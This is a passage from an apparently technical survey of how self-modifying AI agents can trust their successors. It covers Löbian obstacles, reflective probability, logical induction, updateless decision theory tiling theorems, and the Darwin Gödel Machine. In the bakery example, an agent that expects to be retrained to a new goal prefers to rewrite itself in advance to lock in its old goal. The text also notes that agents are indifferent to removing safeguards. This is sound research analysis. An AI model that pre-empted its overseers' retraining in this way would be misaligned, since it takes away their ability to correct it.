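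If T is plain ZFC, the agent cannot use line 3. It has no such proof that waiting is acceptable, so it falls back to pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and warn that a solution to one must not bring back the other. The chain of weaker theories avoids both problems for a while. An agent that starts with T(7) could put off pressing seven times, but the version with T(0) would press.

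The obstacle and inconsistency are different failures. A controller that uses ZFC turns down a good upgrade because it fails to prove a true sentence about its successor, but this does not make its theory inconsistent. A controller with the trust axiom does have an inconsistent theory, and by explosion it can justify any upgrade, including one that kills the greenhouse's plants.

### Passing trust forward

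The chain from T(7) to T(0) ends because each theory proves that a weaker one can be trusted. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for an endless sequence of theories, U(0), U(1), U(2), ..., in which each proves that the next can be trusted and none falls below a fixed strength.

The obvious version, in which each U(n) is Peano arithmetic plus the reflection schema for U(n+1), is inconsistent. Raising every index in a U(0) proof by 1 turns it into a U(1) proof, and U(0) can prove this. U(0) can therefore prove that if U(0) proves 0 = 1, then so does U(1), and by the reflection schema for U(1), 0 = 1. Since U(0) also proves that 0 ≠ 1, it proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

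In their repair, U(n) trusts U(n+1) only if the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard version of set theory. If ZF is consistent, this condition holds for every n, and each U(n) can prove it for its own n by calculation. But U(0) can't prove that the condition holds for all n, so it can't raise all the indices at once. The theories are then consistent if ZF is, but U(0) proves that some number does code a proof of a contradiction in ZF. An agent using U(0) would therefore believe, presumably wrongly, that ZF is inconsistent.

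The button shows why some falsehood was unavoidable. Take any endless sequence in which each theory fully trusts the next, and imagine one agent for each theory. Agent n presses the button unless U(n) proves that some later agent will press it. Then U(n) can reason:

1. Agent n+1 either presses the button or has a theory that proves that some later agent will.
2. In the latter case some later agent will press it, because U(n) trusts U(n+1).
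3. So some agent after agent n presses the button.

Every theory in the sequence proves line 3 for its own n. So no agent presses the button, and every theory has proved something false.

In 2013 Benja Fallenstein constructed an endless sequence of true theories in which each theory proves that the next one's theorems are true, but only those of the form "for every number m, this calculation gives the right result". The statement "the AI does not destroy the world in the first m steps" has that form if the environment is computable. The paradox no longer arises because "some later agent will press the button" does not have that form.

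Fallenstein and Soares show how an agent that maximises utility can use this. Suppose utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent weights the steps 1, ½, ¼ and so on, starting from step 0. Everything after step 10 can then add at most 1/1024 to the total. To show that an action is at least as good as the fallback, the agent proves that, for every pair of cut-off steps, the action's utility up to the first cut-off, plus the most that could follow, is at least the fallback's utility up to the second. Checking any one pair is a calculation, so the limited trust covers the whole statement, and the agent can justify rewrites indefinitely. The method requires that utility be computable and that the weights shrink fast enough, so it does not cover a goal with no deadline, such as the button's.

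### Trust for an unknown number of steps

In the other method from their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff keep a single theory but make its trust depend on an unknown number. They add a symbol κ for a whole number to T and give the theory no further information about it. The new theory, Tκ, has the axiom

if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The theory thus trusts its own proofs, except that each use of trust reduces κ by one. This small reduction is enough to avoid inconsistency, as long as T is true of the ordinary whole numbers. An induction shows that Tκ is true whatever number κ stands for:

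1. If κ is 0, the axiom requires nothing, so it is true.
2. Suppose Tκ is true when κ is n. Then if Tκ proves φ(κ), φ(n) is true.
3. Now let κ be n + 1. The axiom requires φ(κ − 1), which is φ(n), whenever Tκ proves φ(κ). By line 2 this holds, so Tκ is true for n + 1 as well.

Under this method, the greenhouse controller instead takes an action if it can prove that the plants will survive the next κ hours. Suppose it wants to install a successor that will take over in an hour and follow the same rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is positive, the successor will have a proof that the plants survive κ hours from the time it takes over, and the controller can conclude that they survive κ − 1 hours from then. If the controller can also prove that they survive the first hour, it has proved that they survive the κ hours its own rule requires. It can therefore install the successor,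 which can install another by the same argument, and so on without end.

This approach leaves the controller with a strange kind of belief. The controller can't prove that κ is at least 24, so it has no proof that the plants will survive until tomorrow. The designers know that its theorem holds for every value of κ, so they can conclude that the plants will survive for any given length of time, but the controller can't. It is also unclear what κ could mean to an agent that really believed the theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that their technical methods only partly address the underlying puzzles about rational belief.

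### Assertible instead of true

Weaver changed what a proof has to establish. He starts with a simpler puzzle, in which a machine builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own theory. The assistant reports that it has proved A, the sentence the machine needs before it may act. This establishes that A is provable, but the machine can't infer A from that because it has no reflection schema. It has to check the proof line by line, even though the result of the check is already established, so it can never act if the proof is too long to check.

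Weaver's solution uses a predicate W, where W(A) means that A is assertible, in the sense that there is a perfect justification for asserting it. The justification need not be a proof in any particular theory. He adopts the axiom A → W(A) but leaves out the converse, W(A) → A. He also uses intuitionistic logic for sentences that contain W, so he cannot automatically assume "B or not B" when B contains W.

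These restrictions block the liar paradox. Let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬W(L). If L holds, the axiom gives W(L), but L also gives ¬W(L), so L is false. The argument stops there unless the theory also has the converse axiom, by which W(L) implies L. Since L is false, ¬W(L) would then follow. But ¬W(L) is equivalent to L, so the theory would be inconsistent.

A theory built this way proves one sentence stating that all its theorems are assertible, and also that its own consistency is assertible. It does not prove its consistency outright, so it does not violate Gödel's theorem. Weaver shows that if the arithmetic he starts from is true, the theory never proves a false arithmetical sentence or that such a sentence is assertible. It is not enough for the starting arithmetic to be consistent, because if one of its axioms falsely states that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the new theory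 proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

Weaver then gives the machine a more generous rule: whenever A would permit an action, W(A) permits it too. The assistant's report is now enough, because whatever the theory proves is assertible. The rule also helps when the machine needs "A(n) holds for every n" but has proved only that each A(n) is provable. No consistent theory with arithmetic can always infer the first from the second. Weaver's example is the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in this theory". A calculation proves the sentence for any n that doesn't code such a proof, and if some n does code one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. So every instance is provable, and the theory can prove that they are, but the general statement amounts to the theory's own consistency, which it cannot prove if it is consistent. With W, the machine can go from "each A(n) is provable"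 to "each A(n) is assertible", and then to "it is assertible that A(n) holds for every n", which is enough for it to act.

Approving a successor is harder than accepting one report, because the machine must accept in advance every judgment the successor might make. Weaver's safest suggestion is to let the successor search for proofs while the original machine keeps control of the actions. For a self-modifying program, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

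For successors that act on their own, he introduces an endless series of constants, with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. The first machine acts when it can prove that the action makes G assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on for κ₁ layers, that G holds. Its successor needs only κ₂ layers. When the first machine evaluates whether to activate the successor, it can infer that the successor's conclusions will be provable and hence assertible. This adds one layer to the successor's κ₂, giving the κ₁ layers that the first machine's rule requires.

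All the machines use the same theory, so it doesn't weaken from one machine to the next. But the constants must behave like infinitely large numbers, because a descent from any ordinary whole number eventually ends. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number. The first machine also never proves G itself. It proves only a long stack of statements about G's assertibility, and its theory does not let it infer G from them. Weaver thinks some such oddity is probably unavoidable unless one changes the problem.

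### Reflection in a working prover

Fallenstein and Kumar applied the idea to HOL in 2015. Like Harrison, they assumed that a sufficiently large set exists and used it to build a model of HOL within HOL. Every sentence that HOL proves is true in this model. They then showed how to make a given sentence φ mean the same inside the model as outside, which let them derive "if HOL proves φ, then φ" in a real theorem prover.

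Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the assumption about the large set is not among the axioms of the HOL whose proofs the result covers. A stronger theory proves that a weaker one can be trusted, as T(1) does for T(0). To prevent the theories from becoming too weak after a few rewrites, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of such sets and extended the result to model polymorphism, a technique intended for verifying systems that can replace themselves. It resembles the use of κ in Tκ. HOL can't prove these assumptions, so users have to accept them on other grounds. The work provides a way to reason about self-replacing programs, but a designer would still have to build an agent around it.

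### Would a real agent act on proofs?

All these methods assume an agent that waits for a proof before it acts. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard discusses how difficult it is to prove that an AI system will behave ethically, and proposes to estimate the probability of failure and make it as small as possible. He expects future systems to learn models of the world too complex for humans to understand. His example is a company's AI that learns a model of all the relationships in a society, which neither its designers nor its chief executive can follow. Such models make the proof-based approach harder to apply, because someone has to define "harm" in terms of the model before the machine can prove anything about harm.

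Defenders of the approach concede much of this. Fallenstein and Soares call it unrealistic to reason about the physical environment by formal logic, and the announcement of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper describes its content as very far from how a realistic AI would work. But a successor's program is a mathematical object and runs on a chip built to behave predictably. Fallenstein and Soares consider logic a natural tool for reasoning about it, and think that self-improving systems will probably use logic when they need to be very confident about a successor's code. They also expect similar difficulties for systems that don't rely on proofs. An attempt to avoid the obstacle by using probabilities led to almost the same procrastination paradox.

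A commenter on the announcement questioned whether the model was relevant, since one could equally model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy or as a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions. The commenter argued that there might be ten billion other models just as likely to match the systems people eventually build, so work on any one of them would have little chance of being useful. The reply was that research on a hard question has to start from an exact model, because only an exact model lets researchers say exactly what fails. The announcement compares this to chess. A description of a perfect player with unlimited computing power is far from a working chess computer, but someone who can't give even that description doesn't understand the game well enough to build one. The comparison supports studying idealised agents in general, but it doesn't show that agents which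 act on proofs are the right idealisation. According to the announcement, nobody can be certain that the analogy holds.

The better argument for requiring proof is that small risks add up over many changes. If each self-modification has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of ruining the machine's goal, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 modifications is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Tests that are right 99.9 per cent of the time are therefore not good enough for a machine that rewrites itself often. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk, however many changes the machine makes. The remaining risk is mostly in the axioms, where a single mistake about the hardware or the meaning of the goal can affect every rewrite.

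## Trusting a later self by probability instead of proof, from 2013

A machine that acts only on proofs cannot approve a successor that reasons from the same theory, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. A machine could instead estimate how likely the successor is to do well, and install it if the expected result is good enough. It would then need to assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities, and those sentences include a new version of the liar sentence.

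### Probabilities that describe themselves

Suppose a machine gives every sentence A a probability P(A). The assignment is coherent if everything the machine's theory proves gets probability 1 and P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) for all sentences A and B. If the language also has a symbol for P, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "the probability of L is below ½".

If the machine knew its own probabilities exactly, no value of P(L) would work, where L is the sentence "P(L) is below ½". If P(L) were below ½, the machine would be certain that L is true, so P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were ½ or more, the machine would be certain that L is false, so P(L) would be 0.

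Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz found a way out in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a draft from 2013. They asked for slightly less than exact self-knowledge. Their reflection principle says that for all fractions a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then the machine gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(A) < b".

The machine thus knows each of its probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not necessarily exactly. A value of P(L) above or below ½ still leads to a contradiction, but ½ no longer does. The machine is certain that P(L) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and also between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it can remain undecided whether P(L) is below ½. If it gives even odds that P(L) is below ½, then P(L) is ½, as required.

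Christiano and his co-authors proved that some coherent assignment satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

1. Take any coherent assignment P. Collect all the coherent assignments that describe P correctly in the sense of the principle, with P in place of their own probabilities.
2. This collection is never empty. One can interpret the symbol for P as P itself and give probability 1 to whatever is then true.
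3. A mixture of two assignments in the collection is also in the collection. If a sequence of assignments P approaches a limit, and a sequence of correct descriptions of them does too, the second limit correctly describes the first. This step needs the margin of error, and it fails for exact self-knowledge.
4. Under these conditions, a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own collection. That assignment describes itself correctly.

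Kakutani's theorem shows that such an assignment exists but does not give a way to calculate it. No program can calculate any coherent assignment for a theory with enough arithmetic. If a program could do so to any desired accuracy, it could also go through all sentences in order and accept either A or ¬A each time, choosing one that has positive probability together with everything accepted so far. At least one of the two always does, and the program could find it by calculating more digits. The accepted sentences would form a complete and consistent theory whose theorems a program could list, which contradicts Rosser's version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

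The principle lets the machine trust itself in a way that Löb's theorem rules out for a theory. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilities. A probabilistic version would say that if the machine is certain of "if P(A) is above ½, then A", it is certain of A. This fails when A is 0 = 1. The machine gives 0 = 1 probability 0, so by the reflection principle it is certain that P(0 = 1) is not above ½. It is therefore certain of "if P(0 = 1) is above ½, then 0 = 1", because the "if" part is false, but it still gives 0 = 1 probability 0.

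Löb's derivation fails at internal necessitation, the step from □C to □□C. The machine satisfies the reflection principle but cannot be certain that it does. If it were certain of this and of its own coherence, it could repeat the argument that P(L) cannot be below ½. It would then be certain that L is false, although P(L) is ½.

Armstrong's observation removed an obstacle, but *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that he did not prove a positive result about agents that approve their successors. The assignment from 2013 could not serve as a practical basis for one either. Abram Demski's research proposal *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) likens it to prophecy, because it amounts to a machine that can look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. Such a machine can easily trust a successor because it can foresee everything the successor will do.

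### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, drops the requirement that probabilities be coherent at every moment, so that a program can compute them. The program revises its probabilities every day and treats them as prices. A share in sentence A pays $1 if A is true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.3. A theorem prover publishes a few theorems each day.

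The traders in this market are all the programs that can work out in polynomial time (reasonably quickly) which shares to buy and sell each day. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A win or loss counts as possible if it would occur under some combination of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A logical inductor is a series of prices that no trader exploits.

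This weakens an older test of rationality, which you fail if someone can offer you bets that you will accept and that together guarantee you a loss. Demski and colleagues object that the older test tacitly assumes a bookmaker who knows exactly as much as you do. You aren't irrational just because a bookmaker with a faster computer can take your money before you have worked out that 7 × 13 × 17 = 1,547.

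The algorithm considers more traders each day, limits how much each can lose, and merges them into one large trader. It then looks for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the rules require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. The algorithm can be run, but it is much too slow for practical use.

One example is the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", with a new copy for each day. If the price stayed at 40 cents, every copy would be true, and a trader could make 60 cents a share by buying. If it stayed at 60 cents, every copy would be false, and traders would profit by selling. The price therefore settles towards 50 cents. To profit there, a trader would have to switch abruptly from buying to selling as the price reached 50 cents, which the rule about gradual orders prevents.

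Garrabrant and his colleagues proved two kinds of self-trust for this market. The first concerns the axioms and uses one sentence for each day n: "no proof of a contradiction from the axioms is shorter than f(n) symbols", where f is any function that a program can compute, however fast it grows. If the axioms are consistent, the prices of these sentences approach $1 long before anyone has checked the proofs. If the prices stayed lower, a trader could keep buying the sentences cheaply, and each would pay out once the prover had checked every proof shorter than f(n). The price of the full consistency statement, which covers proofs of every length, however, settles strictly between $0 and $1, because no finite check would ever decide the bet.

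The other kind of self-trust concerns later beliefs. If we give the market the information that its price for A will be above 90 cents next year, its price for A today will be at least about 90 cents. If it stayed lower, traders could profit from the difference. This is close to what a machine needs from the reflection schema, which is to treat its later judgment as a reason to believe A without knowing how it will reach that judgment.

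Both guarantees hold only in the long run. A logical inductor may be badly wrong for any finite number of days, and the definition doesn't specify when that period ends. In a discussion under *Working through a small tiling result*, a post about agents that check their successors, its author cites this as a reason to be cautious about whether such probabilities are well grounded on questions of safety.

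### Why trust in beliefs was not enough

An agent that trusts its later beliefs may still not trust its later choices. To choose, it must compare what would happen under each available action, including those it will not take. A market learns from bets that pay out, but a bet on "if I do this, that will happen" is void when the agent does something else. If an agent wrongly expects disaster from a certain rewrite of its program, it never makes the rewrite, so the market never corrects that expectation. Permanent rewrites are even harder to evaluate because their consequences never end. Demski and colleagues doubt that an agent can learn the value of a change whose full effects it cannot see in any finite time.

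Sam Eisenstat found that an agent based on logical induction learns to prefer its own future choices to any list of actions that a fast program can fix in advance, but only over a constant number of steps. The alternatives can't respond to what happens, so they don't include a successor that makes its own decisions.

*Understanding Trust* therefore starts from a simpler case, in which agents have fixed probabilities and calculate perfectly, and examines when they would want to modify themselves. An agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if the first does not prefer to modify the second when given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if earlier versions of an agent with those properties trust the later versions.

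### Agents that do not update

The agents follow updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging example shows why one might want it. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and refusing is worth nothing. But an agent that sees heads and updates its probabilities knows that the $100 is lost, so it refuses. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would make itself pay, so its way of choosing does not tile. A UDT agent uses its prior, the probabilities it had before it saw anything, to work out which response to heads would have been best in advance. It therefore pays without needing to rewrite itself.

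Everitt and colleagues' theorem about goal preservation assumes that the world responds only to what the agent has done. Updateless decision theory (UDT) also covers worlds that respond to predictions of what the agent would do.

Let a policy π assign a response to every observation, and let u be the agent's utility. The version called UDT 1.1 picks the whole policy for which

E(u | the agent's policy is π)

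is largest. E is the expected value according to the prior, and the agent's memory counts as part of what it observes.

The setup then adds self-modifying actions. Each is sure to work and forces certain responses to certain observations. Each also has a look-alike that modifies nothing but that outsiders can't tell from the original. In an example from Demski and colleagues, a robot rewires itself with a soldering iron, and the look-alike is the robot pretending to do so.

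Suppose a bakery's ordering program can rewrite itself on Monday so that it will order 50 kg of flour on Friday. Its effective policy contains the look-alike of that rewrite on Monday and the order for 50 kg on Friday. In general, the effective policy replaces each self-modifying action with its look-alike and includes the responses that the action forces. The paper assumes that this process always ends with one definite result, which excludes endless loops of rewriting.

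The theorem also assumes policy fairness, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. This assumption would fail if a baker paid the program a bonus for having been rewritten, regardless of what it then ordered. The theorem needs some assumption like this because in some possible worlds, agents would lose utility just for staying as they are.

The theorem says that under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. The proof is short:

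1. Let π be any self-modifying policy, and let π′ be its effective policy.
2. π′ contains no self-modification, so it is its own effective policy.
3. π and π′ therefore have the same effective policy, and by policy fairness the same expected utility.
4. So for every self-modifying policy there is one without self-modification that is just as good.

"Does not strictly prefer" allows ties. If a safeguard makes no difference to the agent's utility, the agent has no reason to keep or remove it. A designer who wants it to stay has to ensure that removing it would lower the agent's own utility.

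The result is also less about trust than it appears, because UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses in one calculation and no version of the agent has to rely on another's judgment. With 20 possible observations and three possible responses to each, that calculation compares 3²⁰ policies, about 3.5 billion. A realistic agent puts off some of its thinking until it knows which situation it is in.

### Two buttons

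UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, takes one observation at a time. Its response to observation o is the action a for which

E(u | the agent responds to o with a)

is largest. With 20 observations and three responses to each, it needs only 60 such evaluations. It still uses the prior, and it is uncertain about its own responses to the other observations.

That uncertainty can trap it. In an example from *Understanding Trust*, an agent presses either a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, learns that it is on its second turn, and chooses again. It knows throughout that two green presses earn $10, two red presses earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing.

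Let q be the prior probability that the agent presses green on the other turn, and suppose its choice on this turn doesn't change q. Pressing green is then worth $10 × q, and pressing red is worth $5 × (1 − q). Red is better if q is below ⅓. An agent whose prior puts q at 0.2 expects $2 from green and $4 from red, so it presses red on both turns and gets $5. Each choice is the best response to what the agent expects of itself, and the expectation turns out to be correct.

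If this agent can also take a self-modifying action on its first turn that presses green and forces green on the second, it strictly prefers that action to either button, because the action is worth $10 for certain. UDT 1.0 therefore does not tile in general, and any theorem that it tiles has to assume that such traps are absent. UDT 1.1 compares the pairs directly and presses green twice. UDT 1.0 would do the same if the two turns looked identical to it, because it would then choose a single response for both.

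The simplest theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes policy fairness and what the paper calls policy coordination: if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its responses, judged separately, is at least as good as the agent's own response. The buttons violate this when q is 0.2, since "always green" is the better policy but green looks worse on each turn. Under the two assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action:

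1. Suppose that at some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action m to every action that isn't self-modifying. Then m is its response there.
2. By policy fairness, the agent's effective policy is as good overall as its actual policy.
3. By policy coordination, the effective policy's response at this observation is at least as good as m.
4. But that response is not self-modifying, which contradicts line 1.

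Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this proof. They call policy coordination a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. The agent trusts itself because of that assumption rather than by reasoning about how it makes decisions.

### Trusting a choice before knowing it

Their main theorem replaces policy coordination with assumptions about what the agent knows. The bakery program can illustrate them. Write E[x] for the expected utility if it responds on Monday with x, and E[x, y] if it also responds on Friday with y. Let m be a self-modifying action on Monday, m′ its look-alike, and f the response it forces on Friday. The theorem assumes:

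- Limited self-modification: each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it forces is not itself self-modifying.
- Fine-grained fairness: E[m] = E[m′, f]. Forcing a response is worth the same as giving that response anyway.
- Faith in joint argmax: the program expects at least as much from its best Monday response together with "whichever Friday response belongs to the best pair" as from the best pair written out explicitly. ("Argmax" is the mathematicians' name for the option that gives the highest value.)
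- Action coordination: the program is certain that the Friday response that is best on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair, when the Monday response in the pair isn't self-modifying.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the program is certain that on Friday it will choose the response that is best on its own. It need not know which response that is.

Let Y stand for the description "whichever Friday response belongs to the best pair" and Z for "whichever Friday response is best on its own". In the proof, x ranges over the Monday responses that aren't self-modifying, and y over all Friday responses.

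1. E[m] = E[m′, f], by fine-grained fairness.
2. E[m′, f] is at most the largest E[x, y], since m′ and f are one of the pairs.
3. The largest E[x, y] is at most the largest E[x, Y], by faith in joint argmax.
4. The largest E[x, Y] equals the largest E[x, Z], by action coordination.
5. The largest E[x, Z] equals the largest E[x], because the program is already certain that it will do Z on Friday.

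So E[m] is at most the largest E[x], and the program has no reason to prefer m. Unlike UDT 1.1, it reaches this conclusion without working out its Friday order. It reasons from how it will choose, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle requires.

An appendix proves an earlier version of the theorem. It keeps limited self-modification, fine-grained fairness and knowledge of the decision procedure, but changes the other two assumptions. Under faith in argmax, the agent expects, given any one response elsewhere, that its maximising choice will achieve at least the maximum value. Under naive action coordination, the agent is certain that learning one of its non-self-modifying responses elsewhere would not change which action is best here. It follows that m is no better than its own look-alike.

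The button example shows that the main version covers some agents the earlier theorem excludes. If q is 0.9, green is the best press on its own and also belongs to the best pair, so action coordination holds. Naive action coordination still fails, because learning that the other press is red would make red the better choice. The earlier theorem therefore excludes this agent, even though its expectations about itself are favourable. If q is 0.2, both versions exclude the agent.

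Faith in joint argmax is the most demanding of the assumptions. Suppose the best pair of orders, written out, is worth 60, but the program assigns an expected value of only 57 to whatever its Friday calculation selects, because that calculation might be wrong. The assumption then fails, and fixing Friday's order in advance may look better by up to 3. To satisfy the assumption, the program must have an accurate value for its later choice before it has worked out what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

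The paper presents all these results as preliminary mathematical sketches. The proofs also use expectations about the agent's own expectations, which raises the problem that the 2013 reflection principle was meant to solve. The paper does not build its agents within that framework, and even if it did, no program could compute their probabilities.

### Agents that have not finished thinking

Logical induction would be a more realistic basis, but it fits UDT badly. A UDT agent decides by its prior, so it would act on the logical inductor's early prices. These can be almost anything, because the inductor sets them before it has done any reasoning.

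Demski and colleagues want such an agent to use what it has since worked out whenever that helps it. Their example is a counterfactual mugging with a biased coin. The bias is unknown, every value is equally likely, and you see some practice tosses before the real one. Suppose that on tails the predictor considers what you would have done on heads after those same practice tosses. If heads has probability h given those tosses, paying is worth $100 × (1 − h) − $10 × h. That is positive when h is below 10/11, so UDT uses the evidence and refuses to pay when h is higher. If the predictor instead averages over every series of practice tosses you might have seen, the evidence is irrelevant and UDT always pays. The agent should therefore ignore its later information only where outcomes depend on choices it would have made without that information. Nobody has yet defined a prior that makes an agent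 treat its own unfinished calculations this way.

A logical inductor also prices only finitely many sentences on any given day, and a sentence listing all of tomorrow's prices is too long to be among them. UDT needs probabilities for such sentences because they describe what the agent will have learned. Eisenstat proposed a way to fill in the missing probabilities so that each day's change in price counts as ordinary updating on evidence. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions of this kind would allow a better theorem, but they don't prove one.

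*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an anonymous, undated note with no sign of outside review, claims to remove the need for perfect calculation. Its opening step is easy to verify. The main proof uses faith in joint argmax only once, at line 3, so the agent's preference for modifying itself is at most the amount by which that assumption fails. For the bakery program, that amount is the 3 units in the example above.

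The note then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision, and argues that its average error shrinks to zero. One version of the argument requires, among other things, that the agent's probable response to one observation be independent of its response to another. Another version drops this condition but requires that each pair of responses have a stable average reward and that the agent keep trying every pair, though less and less often. The agent can test a modification for one round by using its look-alike and giving the forced response, so it can learn what the change is worth without changing itself permanently.

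Even if the proofs are correct, an average error that shrinks to zero is a weak guarantee. Suppose the agent misjudges its later choices by 3 units on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The average error goes to zero, but the agent may have a reason to rewrite itself on each of those rounds, and a single rewrite can be permanent. The exploring agent must also survive its experiments. The results assume limited self-modification throughout.

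### Other routes to trust

*Working through a small tiling result* goes back to proofs. It considers a bot that is asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given bot as its successor. The goal is for every bot in a chain of successors to accept the chocolate. A bot is good if this holds for every chain that starts with it. The bot in this example accepts a successor only if a theory T proves the successor good. Because of the Löbian obstacle, this bot can't prove itself good.

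The post redefines a good bot as one that accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves good in the same sense. The diagonal lemma allows this definition because "good" recurs only inside a statement about provability. A bot that accepts exactly those successors that T proves good satisfies the definition immediately. T can prove this, so the bot accepts a copy of itself.

Like Davis's Milawa, this bot never needs to infer truth from provability. It can prove that a proof will exist for each successor, but not that every successor will take the chocolate. Someone outside the system who trusts T's proofs can conclude that they all will. The author says the idea is at least 13 years old and calls it brittle. For instance, the bot rejects a successor that would accept its own successors based on a proof that a proof of their goodness exists.

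In the comments, a reader suggested accepting a small, shrinking chance of failure at each generation. If the limit is 0.05 per cent for the first successor and halves for each one after that, the total chance of failure in an endless chain stays below 0.1 per cent. But by the twentieth successor the limit is about one in a billion, and the machine needs probabilities accurate enough to tell whether that successor meets it. The author replied that the difficulty is having a reason to trust the probabilities at all.

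According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* from January 2026, a second paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), no longer treats self-modifying actions as a separate class that is certain to work. Instead, any action may disrupt the agent's computation, with a probability the agent estimates. This is closer to real machines, where a program can damage itself by filling up a disk. Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), he credits Garrabrant with the idea of improving the theorems by letting instances of a UDT agent communicate. An agent that could send itself a message between the two button presses could agree on green.

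In February 2026 Demski returned to the question of what makes a decision problem fair. He proposed judging a decision procedure only on problems that give it accurate beliefs, meaning beliefs that match how often things happen when agents using that procedure face the problem. UDT does well by this standard, but he acknowledges that someone has to supply its prior. That seems to him a serious drawback when an agent may later describe the world in new terms.

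Abram Demski's current plans give less weight to perfecting decision theory. His page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a model with two logical inductors that update in the ordinary way. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents the progress of AI. The question is when the first should trust the second.

### A later self with a different goal

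All the agents in *Understanding Trust* share one utility function u, and every version of an agent judges by it. The bakery program shows why this assumption matters. Suppose the program values loaves on Monday, and that ordering 50 kg leads to 300 loaves and a profit of £60, while ordering 30 kg leads to 200 loaves and a profit of £80. If it will still value loaves on Friday, it will order 50 kg then, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself on Monday. But if the baker will retrain it on Wednesday to value profit, it will order 30 kg. Rewriting itself on Monday to force the larger order would yield 100 more loaves, so it strictly prefers to do that.

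The main theorem does not apply to this case, because the program cannot be certain that its Friday choice will maximise u. *Agents can get stuck in self distrusting equilibria* starts from the possibility that the theorem excludes, considering agents whose utility function may change over time, so that earlier and later selves may cooperate or conflict. The paper calls an agent dynamically consistent if its future selves endorse its plans and carry them out.

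As with the hospital robot and the pharmacist, a fixed u still allows some learning about goals if u refers to whatever the baker wants. But the program's prior must already contain the answer she gives. If she comes to care about wasted bread and the prior can't describe waste, the theorems don't cover what the program should make of her request or whether it would resist retraining.

*Seeking Collaborators* lists these cases as work still to do. Established models of an AI that learns what people want assume that the people already know their own values, and Demski hopes to cover people who are unsure of theirs. He also wants to drop the assumption that the people and the machine describe the world in the same terms, which is necessary if the theory is to handle de Blanc's ontological crises, but he calls his ideas about this "murky and speculative". He expects that one could completely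 solve tiling for logical inductors and still learn little about when people should trust an AI, because the solution would mainly cover machines whose values are already settled.

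## Machines that change themselves when tests improve, 2025 and 2026

A self-modifying agent does not need proofs or a perfect prior if it tests its changes. The agent writes a new version of itself, and that version's score on a set of tests determines what happens to it. This became practical once language models could write usable code.

### An archive of coding agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe the best-known system of this kind. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot be proved beneficial in practice. Even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as giving a coding agent a new testing tool, can help in one setup and confuse the agent in another. They therefore keep the Gödel machine's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but test its changes on programming tasks instead of requiring proofs.

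The agent is a Python program that calls a language model. It starts with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. It may rewrite its tools, its prompts and the order in which it works. It cannot change the language model, and it cannot edit the outer program that stores the versions and chooses which of them to develop. Each round runs as follows:

1. The outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. Versions with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every version has some chance.
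2. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On the SWE-bench test, the strongest candidates continue to 200 tasks.
5. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

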